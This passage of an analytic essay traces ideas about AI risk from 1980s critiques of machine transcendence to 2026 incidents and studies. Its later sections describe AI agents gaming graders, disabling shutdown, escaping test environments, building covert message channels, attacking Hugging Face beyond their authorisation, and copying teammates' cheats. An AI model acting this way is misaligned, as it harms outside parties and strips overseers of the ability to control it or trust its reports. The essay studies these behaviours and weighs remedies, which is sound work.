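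The more dramatic warnings reached a wider public but were marginal as research. Minsky, though one of the most famous people in AI, published his in a science-fiction book. According to *MarvinMinskySpeaks* (2024), he repeated much of it in an after-dinner speech to the personal computer industry in 1985. *Mind Children* was translated into at least six languages. Vinge's paper soon reappeared in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with readers far outside computing. Vinge reports that people trying to build such machines also expected them to become powerful. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, though the subject would have attracted believers.

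In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls that AI researchers gave "little or no consideration" to what would happen if they succeeded. The last section of the 1995 textbook raised the question but reached no firm conclusion. In the Edge interview, Russell says that around 1994 he didn't understand well why people would fail to control such systems. Success may also have seemed remote. The market for expert systems had collapsed, and at a dinner in 1993 people from Wall Street told him that AI had failed and no longer existed.

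Scholars of technology had access to only some of this work when they wrote their main early studies of machines. Wiener's warning had been in print since 1960, and Minsky's afterword and *Mind Children* were available by the end of 1988. But Turkle, Woolgar, Suchman, Collins and Latour had all published those studies before Weld and Etzioni wrote about the softbot and before Russell and Norvig wrote about the agent that brings in its own dirt.

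## Machine transcendence read as ideology, 1986–1999

Machine transcendence is the vision that intelligent machines will succeed humanity or free human minds from their bodies. Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity, and thought that people might survive by moving their minds into machines. The vision was older than his book. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bolter (1984) recalled that AI specialists had spoken twenty years earlier of creating "a new species for the planet".

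In the 1980s and 1990s, several scholars read predictions of machine transcendence as ideology. They asked why people wanted the predictions to be true and who gained when others believed them, whereas an engineer would probably ask whether they were true. If the vendor of the hospital's bed program promises that it will free every nurse from paperwork within five years, a reader who treats the promise as ideology will notice that the nurses are tired, that the managers would like to employ fewer of them, and that the vendor's contract is up for renewal. These facts help explain why people repeat the promise, but finding out whether it is true will require counting the hours nurses spend on paperwork five years from now.

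### Winner on computer democracy

Winner (1984), in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, defined ideology as a set of beliefs that expresses the needs and aspirations of a group. The essay, which became a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), dealt with a milder hope than Moravec's, that computers would make society more equal and democratic. J. C. R. Licklider of MIT, for example, expected home computers to turn politics into "a giant teleconference". Winner called this kind of belief mythinformation, "the almost religious conviction" that more computers and more information will automatically produce a better world.

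Winner first argued that the belief was wrong. He found four assumptions in it and objected to each.

| Assumption | Winner's objection |
|---|---|
| People are short of information | The US Army was turning away recruits who couldn't read its manuals. They had plenty of information but lacked the skill to use it. |
| Information is knowledge | A new library does little for people whose schooling has not prepared them to use it. |
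| Knowledge is power | A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect his crop, but knowledge can also leave people well informed and helpless. |
| Access to information makes society more democratic | Voting declined as television replaced neighbourhood politics, because watching the news let people feel involved without doing anything. |

Cheap computers would not equalise power either, because large organisations would have better ones. Winner wrote that a personal computer makes its owner no more a match for the National Security Agency than a hang glider makes its owner a match for the US Air Force.

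Winner then asked why such a weak argument appealed to so many people. Enthusiasts mostly prized data such as share prices, airline traffic and military intelligence, which arrive in enormous quantities and soon go out of date. Large organisations need computers to keep up with such data, but households mostly don't. A writer in *Business Week* had nevertheless compared running a home to running a small business with an inventory. Winner concluded that mythinformation expressed the needs of large technical systems and of the people who build, run and sell them. He thought the computer revolution would probably be conservative, because he expected corporations, bureaucracies and armies to benefit most.

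Winner had already argued against the prediction, so his account of its appeal didn't have to refute it. He also allowed that a computerised society could become more democratic if people worked to make it so. He objected mainly to the word "automatically", which implied that nobody had to design institutions or limit anyone's power, and that nobody was to blame if society didn't become more democratic. He thought private companies were making the important decisions and that few people would admit responsibility for the results.

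### Midgley on living for ever as a program

In *Science As Salvation* (1992), based on her 1990 Gifford Lectures in Edinburgh, the philosopher Mary Midgley called the idea of reaching salvation through science "by no means nonsense" but badly confused. The idea came naturally to seventeenth-century scientists, who studied nature to celebrate the God who had made it. She thought their successors had inherited great expectations that narrow modern specialities could not satisfy.

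Midgley's article *The Idea of Salvation Through Science* gives examples from physics. John Barrow and Frank Tipler predicted that life would eventually control all matter and store an infinite amount of information, and added in a footnote that a theologian might call such life omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient. By then our descendants would have become computer programs. Freeman Dyson proposed that they could run on something as simple as cosmic dust. As energy grew scarce, they would live more slowly and hibernate for much of the time, and Midgley imagined them waking up to do mathematics and talk quietly about it.

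Midgley asked what all the stored information was for, since people store things in order to use them. She concluded that the real aim was to avoid death. She found two "groundless superstitions" in these writings, that progress is inevitable and that people are really the same as computer programs. She thought readers overlook them because science has a reputation for honesty, modesty and restraint, and readers don't expect superstition from a physicist. This plausibly explains how a weak argument can get past people who would reject it in a sermon. She added that most scientists don't write such things and that many deplore them.

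Dyson, however, had given reasons for his belief, and whether it was groundless depends on those reasons. He calculated that a civilisation could think for ever on a finite store of energy if it slowed down as the universe cooled. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In such a universe, the temperature probably can't fall below a certain minimum, so the energy would eventually run out. The discovery seriously undermined Dyson's scheme, regardless of how he felt about dying.

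### Noble on a thousand years of religious engineering

The historian David Noble went further than "almost religious", arguing in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that technology and Christianity had developed together. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes him insisting that he meant this "literally and historically" and was not just comparing engineers to priests.

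According to Felix Stalder's review, Noble's *The Religion of Technology* begins its history in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught that the mechanical arts could restore some of the knowledge humanity had lost in the Fall. Noble follows this idea through medieval brotherhoods, Francis Bacon and American engineers to four modern projects: nuclear weapons, space flight, AI and genetic engineering.

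Noble's chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", covers thinkers from the logician George Boole to Minsky and Moravec. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin taught courses on "saving the world" and hoped for a "global algorithm" that would bring peace. Moravec reasoned that if enough copies of a mind existed in different places, permanent death would be unlikely. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, argued that belief in survival after death was compatible with a physical account of the mind, since a machine could replace the brain in supporting the mind. Noble commented, "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?"

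This evidence shows that some important people in AI had religious hopes or used religious language. It is harder to show that religion caused the research. Noble emphasises the space programme, in which Buzz Aldrin took communion on the Moon, but the officially atheist Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into orbit. Stalder thinks the chapter on the atomic bomb is the weakest, because the war left little room for other motives. He also complains that Noble treats all kinds of Christianity alike. Another review, In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, praises the history but says Noble sometimes strains to fit it into his pattern.

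One of Winner's quotations also fits poorly with the line of descent Noble draws from Christianity. The Japanese writer Yoneji Masuda expected the information society to bring a worldwide religious renaissance without a supernatural god, and few Japanese are Christians. People of any religious heritage may hope for transcendence through machines because they are afraid to die.

Noble held the technologists responsible. He wrote that they had shown "blithe disregard" for the harmful uses of their work, and that their technologies had failed to meet basic human needs because that had never really been the aim. He also thought that only a few people could afford the salvation on offer. Ian Bogost later worried that such reverence for technology excuses everybody from responsibility. He suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "God" in ordinary sentences to see whether the meaning changes.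 If it doesn't, the speaker has probably forgotten that somebody chose what the program does.

### Hayles on how information lost its body

*How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles 1999) starts from a scene in Moravec's *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon reads a patient's brain layer by layer, destroying each layer as it copies the contents into a computer. The patient wakes up in the machine as the same person. Hayles, a literary scholar who had also trained in chemistry, thought this was a nightmare. She wanted to know how an intelligent man could believe that a mind would survive such an operation unchanged.

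She traced the belief to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener gave information a mathematical definition. In Shannon's theory, choosing one of N equally likely messages conveys this much information:

I = log₂ N bits

A note that names one of eight hospital beds carries three bits, because 2³ = 8, and so does a shout down the corridor that names the same bed. This measure of information leaves out both the medium and what the message means to the nurse who receives it, which is why engineers found it useful. Hayles argued that people then slid from measuring information separately from its medium to imagining it as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could move between media unchanged. By the 1950s Wiener was suggesting that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being.

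The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures only how much a message narrows down the possibilities. It doesn't show whether everything that matters about a person is a message.

Hayles also asked whose hopes Moravec's story expressed. The patient resembles what she calls the liberal humanist subject, a person who owns himself and has a body rather than being one. Feminist critics had pointed out that this supposedly universal person was usually a white European man. In Hayles's reading, Moravec gives this man immortality on top of his other privileges, even though the story seems to abolish him.

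She also objected more directly that the human body carries a long evolutionary history that machines do not share, so human awareness should differ from anything in a computer. This is a good reason to doubt that a mind would stay the same in a metal body, but it is a weaker objection to a computer that also simulated the patient's old body, including its hormones.

Hayles read Weizenbaum the same way she read Moravec. She wrote that by 1999 it was no longer clear that machines could not make sophisticated judgments, sometimes more accurately than people. But Weizenbaum's demand that humans stay in control was ethical, and she thought it assumed that conscious control is the essence of being human. In her view, people had never had that much control, because they think with the help of tools and other people. She cited Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a navy ship. When the steering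 system failed, the crew fell back on charts and pocket calculators, and together they found a workable routine before any one of them had figured it out individually.

Hutchins shows that a group can solve a problem no member has solved alone, but a particular person can still have to answer for the result. If the ship he studied had run aground, the navy would still have sent for the captain. Weizenbaum's objection to computers in courtrooms likewise doesn't assume that judges think unaided. A judge relies on clerks and law books, but people can still ask her to defend her sentence.

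### Weizenbaum on his successors

Weizenbaum disliked *Mind Children* even more than Hayles did. *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* records a conversation Pörksen had with him in the late 1990s, first published in German in 2000. Pörksen asked whether anyone should take such forecasts seriously. Weizenbaum said that nobody needed to fear becoming a robot's pet, and that arguing with Moravec about feasibility was "a losing game" that only encouraged further work. But he took very seriously the picture of a human being as a machine that engineers could decode, correct and replace.

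He accepted that people process information but objected to the claim that they do nothing else. In his example, a hand on the shoulder means one thing to a young man who has just quarrelled with his girlfriend and another to a criminal in a station waiting room. A complete description of the pressure on the skin would not distinguish the two meanings.

Weizenbaum had also accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". He noted that the Nazis had described Jews as vermin, and he thought that calling people meat machines destroyed respect for them in the same way. Pörksen said he didn't see the purpose of the comparison. Weizenbaum replied that, as a German Jew, he could hardly help making it, and that he did not think Moravec was a Nazi. Metaphors can make cruelty easier, but mechanical ones don't always do so, since doctors have compared the heart to a pump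 for centuries, mostly in order to keep people alive.

Pörksen suggested that Moravec and Minsky were only repeating the old dream of the golem, the clay man that a Prague rabbi brought to life in legend. Weizenbaum answered that the dream's age proved it was powerful, not that it was harmless. He was right about that, and its age doesn't prove that the dream is impossible either.

He expected machines like Moravec's only after many more generations, if ever. Less than thirty years later, programs outdo most people at a wide range of intellectual work, though nobody has moved a mind into one. His best remark in the interview, that people should not measure human dignity by what a machine can or can't do, doesn't depend on his forecast. Anyone who took comfort from AI's failures in the 1990s can no longer do so.

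### What a motive can show

A belief with religious origins isn't necessarily false, as Noble's own example of Newton shows. According to Stalder's summary of Noble, Newton saw himself as a prophet and wanted to understand the mind of the creator, but his laws of motion still work.

The origins of a belief can affect how much weight to give the fact that someone holds it. Suppose an expert with no stake in the matter has a 0.9 probability of saying that minds can move into machines if they can, and a 0.1 probability if they can't. Hearing her say so should multiply a listener's odds by nine (0.9/0.1). An enthusiast who is terrified of death might have a 0.95 probability of saying it if it is true and 0.85 if it is false, so his word should multiply the odds by only about 1.1. A listener who learns his motive should give his testimony almost no weight, but has no reason to think he is wrong.

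Moravec's arguments still need checking one at a time. In *Mind Children*, he estimated that ten trillion operations a second would match the brain's raw power and that a personal computer would reach that speed by about 2030; ordinary graphics cards reached it around 2017. He also predicted that people would move their minds into machines, which hasn't happened. Because he had the same hopes when he made both forecasts, studying his motives would not have told anyone which one to trust.

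The method can also be applied to critics. Joerges observed that social scientists had long associated technology with death, while computer scientists had begun to describe it as a new form of life. Marx contrasted living labour with the dead labour of machines, and Max Weber called a lifeless machine "reified mind". Geoff Simons of Britain's National Computing Centre, by contrast, announced the birth of superior creatures he named *machina sapiens*. Scholars brought up on Marx and Weber may accept weak evidence that a machine will never come to life, just as enthusiasts may accept weak evidence that it is doing so. Weizenbaum's "many more generations" could be an example of the scholars' bias.

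### The hope and the warning

These authors had little to say about the warning that machines may pursue the wrong goal, which is different from the hope that machines will succeed us. Winner was writing about democracy. In the visions Midgley attacked, the beings who take over the universe are our own descendants, so she had no particular reason to ask what would happen if machines had other aims. Noble worried about the harmful ends of governments and engineers. Weizenbaum set aside any danger from the machines themselves.

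Hayles came closest. She quoted Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in old age that he saw no reason why machines that could have more fun than people shouldn't take over and enslave us. She replied that people could think of intelligent machines as partners instead. But whether such a partnership is safe depends partly on what the machines are trying to achieve. Hayles found it reassuring that machines don't share our evolutionary history, because this limits how closely people can merge with them. This difference is also a reason for concern, because much of what people leave unsaid when they give instructions comes from that history.

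Wishful thinking explains the hope of mind transfer much better than the warning about programs that pursue goals. A person who wants to live forever has a motive for believing in mind transfer, but no obvious motive for believing that a hospital bed program will turn ambulances away. Other motives might explain a warning, since apocalyptic religion promises disasters as well as paradise and a programmer may enjoy hearing that his work could end the world, but critics would need separate evidence for these. Minsky, who appears in Noble's chapter on the immortal mind, also warned that a powerful goal-achieving program might put its goals ahead of ours. A reader who dismissed everything he wrote about machines because of his hopes would dismiss this warning too, although it can be judged without knowing anything about him.

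Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres applied the method to present-day AI in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They asked why companies treat artificial general intelligence, a system meant to handle almost any intellectual task, as obviously worth building. They traced the goal to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and through them to twentieth-century eugenics. These movements include both people who promise utopia and people who warn that AI could kill everyone. Gebru and Torres argued that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps companies avoid accountability.

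James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of this argument in 2023. They called it a conspiracy theory that lumped together people with very different politics, which resembles Stalder's complaint about Noble. But Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can properly test the safety of a system built for one purpose, but not of one with no defined task. This safety argument doesn't depend on whether a company's founders have any connection with eugenics.

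## The two descriptions applied to systems trained on goals, 2000–2026

In early planning programs such as Shakey's, a person typed in the goal. The general-purpose systems that worried Gebru and Torres are large neural networks that companies train, and these can pursue objectives that nobody typed in. Their makers have to find out what those objectives are by watching what the networks do.

### Objectives that nobody wrote

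In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training software then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. In the 2010s researchers used this method to train neural networks that played Atari games and Go. Since about 2022 companies have also used it on language models, which first learn to predict text people have written.

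Suppose a model cheats on a share p of its attempts. Cheating earns a reward of 1 with probability c, and honest work earns the same reward with probability h. The average reward is then:

pc + (1 − p)h = h + p(c − h)

Training makes a model cheat more often whenever cheating succeeds more often than honest work. If honest work succeeds 30 per cent of the time and cheating 50 per cent, a model that cheats on half its attempts succeeds 40 per cent of the time, while one that cheats on 1 per cent succeeds 30.2 per cent of the time. On an impossible task honest work never succeeds, so training favours any cheat that ever gets past the grader. The model must try the cheat at least once, because training can only strengthen what the model already sometimes does.

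The objective can go wrong in the reward itself or in what the network learns from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a network trained on a boat-racing game circled to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. The reward was wrong, and a careful person could have seen this by reading the scoring rule. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a subtler failure. They rewarded a network for reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the right-hand end. Although the reward was correct, the network had learned something that only coincided with it during training.

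Russell and Norvig's 1995 agent was judged by a measure imposed from outside. The coin game shows that a network can score perfectly on such a measure while pursuing a different goal. Lindgren and Holmström wrote in 2020 that people create AI and so encode human intentions in it. That is true of the reward, but less true of what the network learns from it. If short waits always coincided with an empty waiting room while a hospital was training its bed program, the program might learn to keep the room empty by leaving patients outside in ambulances.

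### Why a chess robot might object to the off switch

Vinge never explained why a fast machine would try to escape. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play while switched off, so if it can foresee someone switching it off, it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death. More computers would let it examine more moves, so it has a reason to acquire them, including other people's. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a robot that no longer cared about chess would play less of it. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless someone counteracted them.

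The argument doesn't cover every machine that plays chess. Deep Blue had much the same goal as the robot but never resisted anyone, because it searched only through positions on a board. The argument applies only if the machine has information about its off switch and can act to affect it. The machine's goal must also be open-ended, since a robot built to win a single game would gain little from a second data centre.

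Language models that operate computers can meet the first two conditions. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave several of them simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it, and much more often when the researchers left that instruction out. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that conflicting instructions had only confused the models. When they told models explicitly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, the interference disappeared in their tests.

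Their result counts against the idea that these models want to survive. It fits Omohundro's argument well enough, because his robot protects itself only so that it can complete its task. It also shows that a clear instruction can sometimes counteract a drive.

### Artifact views after ChatGPT

Scholars who describe AI as a social artifact have meanwhile had to say what kind of artifact a chatbot is. In *The uncontroversial "thingness" of AI* (2023), Suchman objected to treating AI as a single thing. She noticed that people argue fiercely about what AI will do but seldom about whether the word refers to anything in particular. Critics who warn about "AI" can therefore help the companies that sell products under that name. She wanted people to say which technology they mean, who runs it and what it does to whom.

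This is good advice for newspaper readers, but a general word is useful when systems that different companies train in similar ways also go wrong in similar ways, as they may. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing. An investigator who treated each company's model as a separate case could miss what they have in common.

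Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They expected it to transform the economy over decades, because hospitals and courts change slowly, for good reasons. They thought catastrophe from a machine with the wrong goal was speculative. They reasoned that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs first, and nobody would put it in charge of large ones. They recommended ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving a program no more access than it needs and monitoring what it does.

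Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied that professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. A more serious objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguard assumes people decide how much power a system gets. A system that can break into other computers may take power during the trial meant to show whether it should be given any.

In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compared large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies. A language model condenses what millions of people have written, much as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know. They argued that people should ask how the models will redistribute knowledge and power, as printing did, instead of whether the models are intelligent agents.

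The comparison to a library explains a lot about a model that has only learned to predict text. Training by reward adds a tendency to try another route when one is blocked, which a library lacks. Bureaucracies also have this tendency, as Winner's example of NASA showed. So a large model could be a cultural technology, as Farrell and his co-authors say, and also have an objective.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, as the work of goal-directed agents

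In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had relaxed their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do, and started tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on a computer by themselves. Each was supposed to work alone, without the internet. OpenAI had told the models to hack but not "to leave the building", as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED put it. Many left their test environments anyway and found one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts a website for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its tests. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

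METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) asks why they did it. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written to each other and to themselves. They looked closely at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

- 97 hoped to learn about the program that would grade their work, or to get access to it.
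- 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other attempts.
- 66 wanted shared equipment or passwords that might prove useful.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

An AI system did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The order is plausible, because many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had got them. They attacked another company to learn how to fool the grader.

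OpenAI's security staff unintentionally tested whether the agents had an objective when, in early July, they rebuilt the system that agents had been using to exchange messages, which erased the messages. By 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages. The bed program similarly finds another way to shorten waits, although in this case new copies of the model found the alternative. The agents also wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Wiener would have expected of a machine with a badly stated purpose.

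The evidence for Omohundro's drives is mixed. The agents did gather resources, and OpenAI says that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected whatever access might help the group. But they didn't consistently protect themselves. Some risked wrecking their own runs so that others could learn about the grader. One with plenty of time left hesitated, then decided its own chance of passing was probably gone anyway and wrote "Sacrifice rational." The chess robot would also guard its goals, but these agents readily adopted goals from strangers on a message board.

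OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces much of this to training. One agent had to give a social-media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received its reward. Another agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, obtained the original, copied it and was also rewarded. OpenAI had also trained models to work in teams through an official channel, and some learned to improvise channels of their own. Nobody at OpenAI intended to teach these habits, but its graders rewarded them.

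### The same break-in, as the work of a company

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it should have known to be flawed, because its culture put growth and speed ahead of safety.

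Even OpenAI's own account gives him a good deal of support. In late May a team there saw agents exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled the trouble in early July didn't understand what this meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI also gave the agents problems without knowing whether all of them could be solved. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed 27 cases to the public and later admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

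OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair point about the cause, since a bad culture at OpenAI can't explain what happened at Anthropic and Meta, but it is a poor defence. Nissenbaum described how people excuse software errors as natural hazards, but a company should prepare for a hazard that the whole industry knows about.

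The attorney general also relies on the description mocked in the complaint, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew that its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". This describes goal-directed agents, and the case would be much weaker without it, because leaving a passive tool such as a calculator unsecured is not reckless. Brenna Bird, the Iowa Attorney General, ran into the same difficulty when she complained that OpenAI "let its powerful tool infiltrate" other networks, since tools do not usually do that by themselves.

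No court has yet ruled on the suit, but the agents' initiative doesn't excuse OpenAI. It chose the rewards, the tests and the safeguards, and it alone could have stopped the runs in June. It can also pay and explain itself. It has since locked away the model mainly responsible, which keeps that model from doing more harm but doesn't hold it accountable.

### Two predictions and two sets of remedies

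Someone who sees the break-in as the work of a company will expect similar incidents wherever competition rewards speed and nobody outside can inspect the tests. The remedy is to change what the company has to do and what it loses if it doesn't. California is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, but the orders are likely to matter more than the penalties.

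Someone who sees AI systems as goal-directed agents will expect trouble wherever honest work can't succeed. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join in. This suggests removing impossible tasks, or rewarding an agent that reports one. Punishing the cheating that a grader catches is riskier, because Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained in this way could keep cheating and leave its intention out of its written reasoning.

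Each side's investigation left out something the other needed. METR agreed with OpenAI not to examine the company's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour, so its report can't show who should have acted. The complaint's opening pages focus on failures of testing and oversight and barely mention rewards. A court could order stronger safeguards but leave in place the training that teaches models to look for gaps in them. In July, before it agreed to those limits, METR had urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them, ideally with independent researchers, The Decoder reports.

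Ordinary safeguards help, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised its surroundings during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. An organisation that runs tens of thousands of agents at once may still see some break out.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

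Some of what happened in July was social in a way that neither description quite covers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined this in 17 experiments. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade tricks to get past the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

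When the agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, where each could see its teammates' programs and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, as did 2 per cent of the others.

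Vaid compares the agents to people, who are less inclined to follow a rule once they have seen someone break it with the group's approval. On this explanation, the agents treat the word "accepted" as permission. When they were told in a line of the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, although the program they saw was the same. A single sentence explaining that the system accepted whatever passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat.

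But 68 per cent is a high rate of copying for something the group had punished. The file also showed agents a method that worked, which would help any program trying to pass the test, whatever its teammates thought. In one experiment, showing a lone agent a working cheat raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and adding that the cheat came from an accepted teammate made no difference. The agents seem to respond both to what the group allows and to what passes the test. A sociologist who studied only the norms would miss the second influence. An engineer who tested each agent alone would have seen a cheating rate of 7 per cent and probably thought the model fairly safe.

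Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Models also differ a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only written notes.

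The people who set up such a team decide what its members see and what counts as accepted, so they share responsibility for the result even if every agent has the same training. Vaid found that when an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 per cent still cheated if the file didn't record whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82 per cent did if the file recorded that it had. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before work is accepted. Catching the cheat afterwards is not enough, since an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Deleting rejected work from the shared file might help, but Vaid has not yet tried it.
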